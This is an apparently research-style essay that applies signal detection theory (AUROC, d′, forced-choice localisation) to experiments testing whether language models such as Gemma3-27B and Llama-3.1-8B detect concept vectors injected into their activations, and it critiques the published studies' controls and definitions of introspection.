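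If training lowered all ten differences by 3, the model would answer no every time, but the order of the trials, the curve and the AUROC would stay the same. Two conditions that differ only in criterion therefore lie on one curve. The refusal experiment on Gemma3-27B left open whether weakening refusal raised sensitivity or only changed the criterion. The original model had no false alarms, while the altered one had a hit rate of 63.8% and a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. An experimenter could settle the question by recording the original model's logit differences and lowering the threshold until 7.3% of no-injection trials exceeded it. If about 64% of injection trials also exceeded it, a change of criterion would be enough to explain the altered model's rates. A much lower figure would mean that weakening refusal had raised sensitivity. Comparing the whole curves is safer than comparing one point,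 because two different curves can cross.

### Converting AUROC to d′

Take one random injection trial and one random no-injection trial. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that this difference is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

For the ten trials, this gives 1.41 × 0.99 = 1.41.

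The conversion requires a curve drawn from graded scores. Yes-or-no answers give only one measured point, which straight lines join to the corners. The area is then ½ + (H − F)/2, the same as accuracy when half the trials include an injection. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that straight lines generally underestimate sensitivity, and the error is large for a model that rarely says yes. For example, with a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the straight-line area is 0.60, but d′ is 1.73, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89.

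### Unequal variances

A curve can also test the assumption that evidence varies equally on both kinds of trial. Let the evidence have a standard deviation of 1 on no-injection trials, and a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ on injection trials. At threshold k, z(F) = −k and z(H) = (μ − k)/σ, so

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) · z(F)

Plotting z(H) against z(F) therefore gives a straight line with slope 1/σ. A slope of 1 means equal variances, and a slope below 1 means the evidence varies more on injection trials.

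Slopes below 1 are common in people. The median slope was 0.86 in one visual detection experiment in *Stage 2 Registered Report*. Slopes for language models can be further from 1. When Cacioli compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions at temperature 1, the slopes were 0.54 to 0.63 for two assistant models and 0.78 and 0.84 for a base model. The lowest slope means that the evidence varied almost twice as much for correct answers as for incorrect ones.

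Variance can be unequal in injection experiments because a model may detect some concepts and miss others entirely. DeCarlo's *Signal Detection Theory With Finite Mixture Distributions* develops the theory for a similar case, in which a signal shifts the evidence only if the observer is paying attention. The table shows what happens if half the concepts have a d′ of 3 and the other half a d′ of 0.

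| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ from this point alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 2.3 |
| 2.3% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 16% | 57% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.7 |

All four rows describe the same model with different criteria. The strictest criterion gives more than three times the d′ of the laxest, so a cautious model can look much more sensitive than a lax one even when both have the same evidence. The slope averages 0.45. If Gemma3-27B's concepts are mixed in this way, relaxing its criterion should lower d′. An unchanged d′ after weakening refusal would then suggest that sensitivity had increased.

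A slope below 1 could come from two distinct groups of concepts or from a continuous spread from easy to hard, because either would make the evidence more variable. Memory researchers have similarly suggested that unequal variances arise because people learn some items better than others, but Spanton and Berry (2020) wrote in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory* that nobody had yet verified a psychological explanation. With language models, researchers can check more directly by measuring each concept's evidence separately. The 32% boundary between easier and harder concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* doesn't show that there are two distinct groups, because the researchers chose it to make the two groups' vectors as separable as possible.

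When the variances differ, √2 · z(AUROC) still gives a sensitivity that doesn't depend on the criterion, usually called dₐ. Writing s for the slope,

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s · z(F)]

Cacioli prints this formula with s multiplying z(H) instead. That is correct only if s is the signal's standard deviation divided by the noise's, but the paper defines s as the inverse.

### Three sources of graded evidence

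Yes–no logit differences are the most precise source of graded evidence, but they are easy to misuse. If every trial has the same prompt, all the no-injection trials have nearly the same logit difference. An injection that always raises the difference by 0.01 would then give an AUROC of 1, although it would hardly ever change an answer. The experimenter has to vary the wording or the surrounding text on trials with and without injection, so that AUROC compares the effect of the injection with ordinary variation. Logits for the first word may also mislead if the model would normally give a long reply.

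An ROC curve can also be built from stated confidence, which doesn't require access to the logits. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell words they had generated from words they had been given. It scored each answer by the model's confidence rating, counted as positive if the model chose one source and negative if it chose the other. In an injection experiment, a confident "yes" would score highest, a confident "no" lowest, and hesitant answers in between. A scale with r levels gives only r − 1 points on the curve. Stated confidence may also be a poor guide to the evidence inside the model. Cacioli cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

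Repeated sampling scores each trial by the share of yes answers over many runs. It works with free-text replies and with models whose logits are private. With enough runs, it ranks trials in the same order as the logit difference. But it distinguishes trials poorly when a model rarely says yes. Trials with logit differences of −6 and −8 have yes rates of 0.25% and 0.03%, so 20 runs of each would usually produce no yes answers.

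Cacioli tried to trace a curve by asking models to be less or more cautious, using liberal and conservative system prompts, but neither prompt moved the criterion in clear steps. The conservative prompt also made the models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and lowered their sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25.

### Ferrara's null result

Ferrara's Open-Weight Masked Introspection tested whether eight open-weight models could detect changes to their own activations. The experiment altered a model's activations while it read a question from a standard benchmark, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. Ferrara paired each altered run with an unaltered sham run on the same question. The alterations included zeroing, rescaling and replacing activations, but none added a vector for a known concept.

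| Part of the study | Models | Complete pairs | d′ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several strengths, one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | 11,216 | 0.004 (0.002 to 0.006) |
| One layer | All eight | 508 | 0.000 (−0.041 to 0.043) |
| Several layers and components | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | 1,113 | 0.022 (0.000 to 0.046) |

The 11,216 pairs gave an AUROC of about 0.5007, meaning the yes rate was 0.14 percentage points higher on altered runs than on sham runs. The interval for d′ excludes zero, but Ferrara doesn't count the result as detection, because the effect is tiny and its sign depends on how unreadable answers are scored.

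With so many pairs, it is useful to ask how large the effect could be. Ferrara used an equivalence test, which sets a margin around 0.5 and tests whether the data rule out an AUROC outside it. The data ruled out an advantage of 0.15 percentage points of AUROC or more (p < 0.0001), but not an advantage of 0.10 points (p = 0.081).

This precision applies to only two models. Five of the eight have between 10 and 88 complete pairs each. If a model says yes on about 30% of trials, as Phi-4 did, 88 pairs leave d′ uncertain by roughly 0.4 in either direction.

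The AUROCs also come from yes-or-no answers, so they would be close to 0.5 for any model that nearly always gives the same answer. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had a d′ of 0.53 but an AUROC of 0.511. Both figures match two yeses in 88 altered runs and none in 88 sham runs, which is too little data to show whether the model detects the alterations.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B at several strengths is more informative. Its d′ of 0.017 and AUROC of 0.5005 imply that the model answered yes on about 2.5% of both kinds of trial. At that false-alarm rate, a d′ of 0.5 would have produced a hit rate of about 7%. The actual hit rate was only about 0.1 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, so a strict criterion can't explain this null result under the equal-variance model.

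### What the trained model and the probes add

The model that Ferrara trained to report interventions reached the 5.15 ceiling, so the scoring can register detection. But the training used only one intervention, which replaced the activations of the first three tokens with a random direction, so the test doesn't show that a model could learn to report every alteration in the study.

Ferrara also trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) to tell altered runs from sham runs. At the altered layer, the probes correctly classified 95.8% of 48 new examples for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B. Ferrara retrained each probe 200 times on shuffled labels, and none did as well. At later layers, the probes made no errors on the 48 examples, though the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

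Ferrara concludes from this that the failure lies between the internal state and the model's answer. The probes show that the alterations left a clear trace, but each probe used an average over all the tokens in the prompt, whereas the model's answer starts from the activations at the last token. The trace may be easy to find in the average and still be weak or absent at the last token. The probes also learned from labelled examples of altered and sham runs, which the untrained models never had.

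### Confidence that changes when the answer doesn't

In the eight-model part of the study, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" on all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs with readable answers, so its yes-or-no AUROC was exactly 0.500. But its average confidence in that answer was 0.858 on sham runs and 0.620 on altered ones. Ranking the runs by confidence, with lower confidence in "no change" counted as stronger evidence of a change, gives an AUROC of 0.647, or a d′ of about 0.53. The 95% interval for the AUROC is 0.572 to 0.723, which corresponds to a d′ between 0.26 and 0.84.

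The interval is probably too narrow because it treats every trial as independent, although the trials came from only 24 benchmark questions, with up to four of each kind per question. Ferrara ran the models at temperature 0, so some of the repeats may be nearly identical. If all four trials of each kind were identical for every question, the interval would be about twice as wide and would just reach 0.5. This was also the highest result among eight models, and only one other, GLM-4-9B, showed an effect of the same kind, which was weaker.

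The result could reflect masked detection, in which the model has evidence of the change but a fixed bias toward answering "no" prevents that evidence from changing its answer. It could also reflect general disruption, in which altering the model's activations makes it less confident about everything. A control question could separate these explanations. If the model's confidence in answering "no" to "Is the Earth flat?" fell by the same amount, the fall would not be evidence of detection. Ferrara did not run this test.

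Several other findings support disruption as the explanation. In the part of the study that varied layers and components, the share of unreadable answers rose from 11.1% on sham runs to 14.4% on altered ones. In seven of the eight models, random disturbances also produced more reports of a change than the targeted intervention did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input, which suggests that they respond at most to something irregular. If Qwen's confidence and answers depended on the same evidence, it should also have answered yes more often on altered runs in the larger set of trials, unless most of those alterations were weaker.

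The confidence scores may be ambiguous too. The average fell by 0.24, but AUROC reached only 0.647. Both figures would fit if confidence fell almost to zero on perhaps three altered runs in ten and barely changed on the rest. A confidence of zero attached to "no change" could mean that the model doubted its answer, or that it treated the number as the probability of a change, in which case the lower scores would be evidence against detection. The individual scores would show whether this happened.

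### Why larger models can still detect injections

Ferrara's result doesn't contradict the positive findings in larger models, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect detection.

Model size is one difference, but it can't be the only explanation, because Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters could locate concept injections in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, at least at their best settings.

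The layer and strength of the change also matter. In the test of all eight models, Ferrara altered layer 16, which is two thirds of the way through the smallest model but a third of the way through the deepest. Gemma3-27B did best with injections at layer 37 of 62, and Lindsey's best layer was at a similar relative depth. Those studies searched many combinations of layer and strength and reported the best, whereas Ferrara's main figures average over the settings tested. Ferrara also tested three models at six layers, from 8 to 31, and found no detection at any of them, so a poor choice of layer is at most part of the explanation.

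The kind of change may matter as well, since even models trained to detect concept vectors often miss other kinds of vector.

Ferrara also asked the question differently, adding it to an unrelated benchmark item and requiring an answer in a fixed data format. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that detection can depend heavily on the prompt, so a null result with one prompt is weak evidence about what the same model would report with another. Running Ferrara's procedure on Gemma3-27B, with concept vectors and Lindsey's prompt, would show which of these differences matters.

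### A yes-shift raises the whole curve

An ROC curve removes the effect of a constant preference for yes or no, but it doesn't remove the effect of a shift toward yes caused by the injection itself. That shift raises the scores of injection trials only, so it changes their rank in the same way that detection would.

In the ten-trial example, the logit difference averages −1.56 on injection trials and −3.70 on the others, a gap of about 2.1. Suppose the injections also raise the logit difference by 2.1 on control questions. Subtracting 2.1 from each injection trial leaves −0.9, −2.6, −3.9, −4.7 and −6.2. The injection trial now scores higher in only 12 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.48 and the apparent detection disappears. In Llama-3.1-8B, a real example, injections moved answers to detection and control questions by almost exactly the same amount.

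An experimenter can correct the curve by asking a control question on every trial, using the same vector if the trial has one, and subtracting the control question's logit difference from the detection question's before ranking the trials. Ferrara's study had no such control questions, so its AUROCs near 0.5 could in principle reflect some detection offset by a bias in the opposite direction, although the two would have to cancel almost exactly in both of the models with the most data.

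## Stricter comparisons: forced choice and matched disturbances

In a forced-choice test, the experimenter injects a vector on every trial and asks the model to locate it. The model must name a location, so neither a constant preference for "yes" nor a shift toward "yes" caused by the injection can make its answer correct.

In its version, *Detecting the Disturbance* lists ten sentences in the prompt and adds a concept vector to the tokens of one of them. It starts the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and reads the logits for the numbers 1 to 10. Because the "yes" is already written, a push toward saying "yes" can't change the answer.

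Let bⱼ be the model's usual preference for number j, s any push that the injection gives to all ten numbers, and D the extra score for the sentence with the vector. If that is sentence i, the scores are

Lᵢ = bᵢ + s + D, and Lⱼ = bⱼ + s for every other sentence

The model picks the number with the highest score. Because s is the same in all ten scores, it doesn't affect which one is highest. The preferences bⱼ can affect the choice, so the experimenters move the vector through all ten positions in the same list. A model that always answers "3" is then right on one trial in ten.

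### Converting accuracy to d′

With two places, the model is right when the evidence at the injected place exceeds the evidence at the other. AUROC is the chance of the same outcome for a random pair of trials, so the proportion correct, P, converts to d′ in the same way:

P = Φ(d′/√2), and d′ = √2 · z(P)

With m places, the evidence at the injected place has to exceed the evidence at all the others. If it equals x, each of the others is lower with probability Φ(x), and all m − 1 are lower with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over the possible values of x gives

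P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The integral has no simple inverse, so a computer tries values of d′ until the predicted accuracy matches the observed accuracy.

| d′ | 2 places | 5 places | 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 76% | 49% | 34% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The formula assumes that the evidence varies independently and by the same amount at each position, and that the model is not biased toward any position. If the vector appears at every position equally often, such a bias can only lower accuracy, which makes the formula understate d′.

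### Ten sentences and two strengths

*Detecting the Disturbance* tested Llama-3.1-8B, whose yes-or-no answers had shown only a general shift toward yes. In the ten-sentence task, the model reached 88% accuracy (d′ of about 2.9) at layer 2 with a strength of 5, 76% (about 2.3) at layer 3, and 65% (about 1.9) at layer 4. The 88% is the best result from 77 combinations of layer and strength, but each combination had thousands of predictions, so choosing the best inflates it very little. The use of only ten concepts is a more serious limitation.

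A d′ of 2.9 from this task isn't directly comparable with one from sampled yes-or-no answers, because taking the top-scoring number avoids sampling noise, and anything that affects all ten sentences equally, such as the wording of the prompt, cancels out here but not in a yes-or-no test.

In another task, two sentences received the same vector at different strengths, and the model had to name the one with the stronger injection. At layer 3, with strengths of 7 and 3, it was right 83% of the time. That gives a d′ of √2 × z(0.83), or about 1.35, for telling them apart.

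With strengths of 6 and 2, accuracy was only 73%, which gives a d′ of 0.87. If the evidence rose in proportion to strength, both pairs would give the same result, because the strengths in each pair differ by 4. With 600 predictions per pair, sampling error is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. The evidence seems to rise more between strengths 6 and 7 than between 2 and 3, which fits Rivera and Africa's finding that their trained model ignored weak injections.

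Position preference matters more with only two options. Suppose a model with a d′ of 1.35 strongly favours sentence 1. It might answer "1" on 99.1% of trials when sentence 1 has the stronger injection, and on 67.7% when sentence 2 does. Its accuracy is then 66%, which converts to a d′ of only 0.57. An experimenter who records the two rates separately can recover the correct value:

d′ = [z(0.991) − z(0.677)] / √2 = 1.35

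To correct for the preference, the experimenters measured the logit for "1" minus the logit for "2" with nothing injected, and subtracted this baseline from the same difference in every trial. They also ran each pair of sentences twice, swapping the strengths, so that a preference for either sentence would help in one run and hurt in the other. The 83% figure is therefore based on corrected logits rather than the answers the model would have given, while the 88% figure needed no such correction.

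### Why only early injections worked

Both abilities disappeared when the experimenters injected the vector in later layers. Accuracy on strength comparison averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30, and accuracy on localisation was at or below chance from layer 11 onward.

The paper attributes this to the time the model needs to form an answer. The injection changes the activations on one sentence, but the answer comes from the last token of the prompt, so components called attention heads have to carry the information from one to the other. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, all 32 heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the injected sentence on every trial. But the logit lens gave the right answer only 28% of the time at layer 4, rising to 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. An injection at layer 20 of this 32-layer model leaves few layers in which to form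 the answer.

The paper also reports that activations drift back toward normal after an injection, and gives this as another reason why late injections fail. This reason is weak, because a late injection has fewer layers to fade over. The injection's size relative to the activations may matter more. The vectors all had length one before scaling, and activations usually grow from layer to layer, so an injection of the same strength is a relatively smaller disturbance late in the model.

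### Locating an injection without reporting it

Victor Godet, who had argued that noise explained the yes-or-no results in small models, became less sceptical after running a localisation test. *Introspection via localization* (2025) describes injecting one of 50 concept vectors into one of five sentences, again with the "yes" written in advance. Across open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose above chance at around 1 billion parameters and improved with size. Gemma3-27B reached 98% with injections at layer 18 of 62. That figure comes from 50 predictions, so the 95% interval for the d′ of about 3.6 extends down to about 2.5, even before allowing for the choice of the best layer.

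Godet suggests that the difficulty in the yes-or-no test may lie in verbal report, because a model that can locate an injection still seems unwilling to admit noticing one. If unwillingness means a constant preference for "no", it can't explain the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters had removed any such preference by subtracting the baseline, and the logits still showed no more detection than on the control questions. Both tests also included injections at layer 0 and strength 2, where the model located the "origami" vector every time, so information about the injection was reaching the choice between numbers even though it wasn't reaching the choice between "yes" and "no".

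Reluctance is more plausible in Gemma3-27B, where weakening refusal greatly increased the number of reports. Even there, the two tasks may rely on different signals, because yes-or-no detection worked best with injections at layer 37 and localisation at layer 18. Localisation may also be easier because the model can compare the five sentences with each other, whereas detection requires comparing its current activations with its normal ones.

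Even in a forced-choice test, an injection might make the model pick the injected sentence whatever the question. Commenters on *Introspection via localization* raised this possibility, and Godet tested it by asking, "Which sentence do you prefer?" Accuracy fell to chance, which rules out an effect that occurs with every question.

Another commenter then tried more questions on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked about abstractness, the model picked the injected sentence at least as often as when asked about an injected thought. Many of the vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence seem more abstract. Godet took the result as further support for introspection, since an injected thought could well seem abstract or prominent. But a model could also pass by choosing the sentence whose meaning had changed most, without registering any change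 to its activations. High accuracy shows that the model uses the altered activations, but not how it interprets the alteration.

### What to compare an injection with

The same question arises for yes-or-no tests, because d′ always measures how well a model separates injection trials from some alternative. The table shows a hypothetical model that says yes on 30% of injection trials, with only the comparison changing from row to row.

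| Comparison trials | Yes rate | d′ of injection trials against them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing injected | 1% | 1.80 |
| A random vector of equal length | 10% | 0.76 |
| A random change that disrupts the model equally | 25% | 0.15 |
| Text that pushes the model toward the concept | 40% | −0.27 |

The first comparison shows that the model responds to injections, but the other rows show that it responds to most disturbances, and slightly more to text than to an injection.

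#### Random vectors of equal length

Lindsey injected random vectors into Claude Opus 4.1. The model detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it reported only 9 of 100. With concept vectors at strength 2, a quarter of that length, it succeeded about 20% of the time, even though success also required naming the concept. So the model is much more sensitive to concept vectors than to random ones.

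The model is still somewhat sensitive to random vectors, though. It gave no false alarms in 100 empty trials, and if random vectors had no effect, the chance that all nine reports would fall on the random-vector trials would be about 1 in 600.

Lindsey also reversed the concept vectors, which leaves their length unchanged but gives them no obvious meaning. At strength 4, the model detected these about as well as the originals. The words it claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. The model can therefore report a vector that has no recognisable meaning, but the vector does seem to need a direction that the model's activations ordinarily use.

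#### Random changes that disrupt equally

A random vector and a concept vector of equal length don't necessarily disrupt a model equally. The random vector may have little effect on later layers, while the concept vector changes what they compute. A model that detected only how much its processing was disrupted would then report concept vectors more often, and the comparison with random vectors would make it look sensitive to concepts.

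Ferrara's study matches random changes to targeted ones by how much disruption they cause later in the model. Matching at the point of the change isn't enough, because models sometimes compensate in later layers for damage to an earlier one. Ferrara achieved this match for only one of eight models. For another, the random change was too disruptive, and for the other six Ferrara used random vectors of length one. The finding that random changes often produced more reports than targeted ones therefore comes mostly from unmatched comparisons. None of the models could tell altered runs from unaltered ones, so there was also no successful detection that general disruption might have explained. The method would be more informative on a model such as Gemma3-27B, which does report injections.

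Ferrara's design also compares the model's reports with the guesses of an outside reader, a copy of the model that sees only the visible output. If an alteration makes the output strange, the reader can guess that something happened, and so can the altered model when it rereads its own text. A report is evidence of access to internal states only if it is more accurate than the reader's guess. Asking the question before the model has written anything prevents it from using its own output.

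#### Altered text

*Can LLMs Introspect?* compared injections with prompts that push a model toward a concept without intervening on its activations. These "gaslight" prompts added statements such as "You are obsessed with X", with 500 trials for each of 32 concepts. The researchers tested Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B. For injections, they searched over layers and strengths and reported the settings at which each model did best.

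In the two-option version, the prompt mentioned only injections and empty trials, and the model answered with a number. In the three-option version, the researchers told the model that a third of trials would have an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither. They varied the order of the options because the models were often sensitive to it.

The Llama models could separate injections from empty trials with both of the prompts tried, Gemma only when the prompt took the form of a conversation, and Qwen with neither. Even the models that succeeded often labelled gaslight trials as injections, and none reliably separated the two when given all three options. With one prompt, Llama-70B called its injection trials "thought injection" and "prompt manipulation" about equally often. The paper concludes that the models respond to something unusual rather than specifically to interference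 with their activations.

The two-option result is weak evidence for this because a model that has just read that it is obsessed with apples has to choose between "injected thought" and "nothing", and neither fits. The three-option version is fairer, but the model could identify the trials where the manipulation is in the prompt just by reading. Failing to do so may reflect confusion about the task or a preference for one option, and the paper notes that some models showed such a preference.

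Success would also be hard to interpret, because a model could pass the test using only its reading of the text and a general sense that something was unusual. It could answer "prompt manipulation" whenever the text told it to talk about something, "injection" whenever something else seemed odd, and "neither" otherwise. According to the paper, passing wouldn't establish introspection, and some prompts probably produce much the same activations as an injection. If the activations were identical, no observer relying on them alone could tell the two apart, and d′ would be zero.

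In two larger models, an out-of-place word was not enough to produce a "yes". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the assistant's "Ok." in the opening exchange with a concept word that makes no sense there, such as "Bread." With the odd word but no injection, neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama-3.1-405B ever claimed to detect a thought. With an injection, the odd word raised detection by up to 11.4 percentage points in Qwen, so the models may combine a visible oddity with an internal one. A single misplaced word is much milder than the gaslight prompts, however, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

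### Causal bypassing

Even a report that closely tracks injections might not depend on the state it describes. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) use the term "causal bypassing" for experiments in which an intervention changes a model's internal state and also causes an accurate report by a separate route. For example, training a model to take risks might also teach it to call itself risk-seeking, without the model examining how it makes decisions.

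Morris and Plunkett originally thought that only Lindsey's detection question effectively ruled this out. A vector for "all caps" is unrelated to the idea of an injection, so they saw no way for it to make the model claim one except through the altered state. They thought naming the concept was much weaker evidence, because an injected vector makes related words more likely anyway.

A commenter then described a possible bypass, in which the injection makes the model more likely to mention the concept and answering "yes" lets it do so. The commenter compared this to a playwright who has a character claim to see an aardvark in order to win a bet about getting the word into a play. Morris and Plunkett conceded in a note added to their post that the detection question might not avoid the problem.

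Lindsey responded to this objection with a variant prompt that invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing, and detection hardly changed. A participant in the discussion proposed a harder test, in which the experimenter tells the model that any injected thoughts will be about one topic but injects another. Claiming a detection would then be a poor way to bring up the injected concept, so a model that was claiming detections only for that purpose should say "no" more often.

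Lederman and Mahowald's data also count against the playwright explanation. Of 4,733 trials on which Qwen reported an injection and named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" on 74.8%. If Qwen had said "yes" in order to talk about the injected concept, we would expect it to go on to name that concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, whereas correct ones took an average of about 43 words with injections at layer 35. In many replies, the claim of detection was clear from the first token. This makes it unlikely that a plan to mention the concept produced most of Qwen's "yes" answers.

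A shift toward answering "yes" caused by the injection is a simpler bypass, because it doesn't require the model to plan anything. Wrong guesses aren't evidence against such a shift, so control questions and forced choice are better tests for it.

### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

Suppose a model detects that something is unusual in its activations but can't tell what. Researchers disagree about whether this is introspection, partly because they define introspection differently.

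Lindsey requires a report to meet four conditions. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact about its state internally, rather than only turning the state into words. Lindsey doesn't demonstrate this last condition directly but argues that the yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence for it. A tendency to say "love" can produce the word "love", but answering "yes" to a question about unexpected thoughts requires a further step. On this view, it can be enough for the model to register only that a thought was unusual for its context.

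Lederman and Mahowald also count detection without identification as introspection. They compare it to psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human self-knowledge, which holds that people often make up plausible explanations of their own behaviour. On this comparison, the model detects that something happened and then makes up what it was.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets a higher standard, requiring the model to have a representation of its own processing. Injection tests show that a model has information that isn't in the text, but a high d′ on these tests doesn't show that the model monitors its own states. The paper gives the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain length. Such a rule could detect injections very accurately without having any representation of itself.

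The researchers don't claim that Lindsey uses this stronger definition, so some of the disagreement is about words. All sides could accept that a threshold on length counts as real sensitivity to injections when the alternative is an empty trial. They could still disagree about whether the model treats the signal as information about itself, a question that experiments can partly test.

The paper suggests looking for a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. It also suggests separating the content the model is supposed to detect from the cue it might be using instead. For example, if a model might be responding only to the length of its activations, an experimenter can lengthen them without injecting a concept in some trials, and inject a concept while keeping the length normal in others. A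 model that reports the first kind of trial but not the second is responding only to length.
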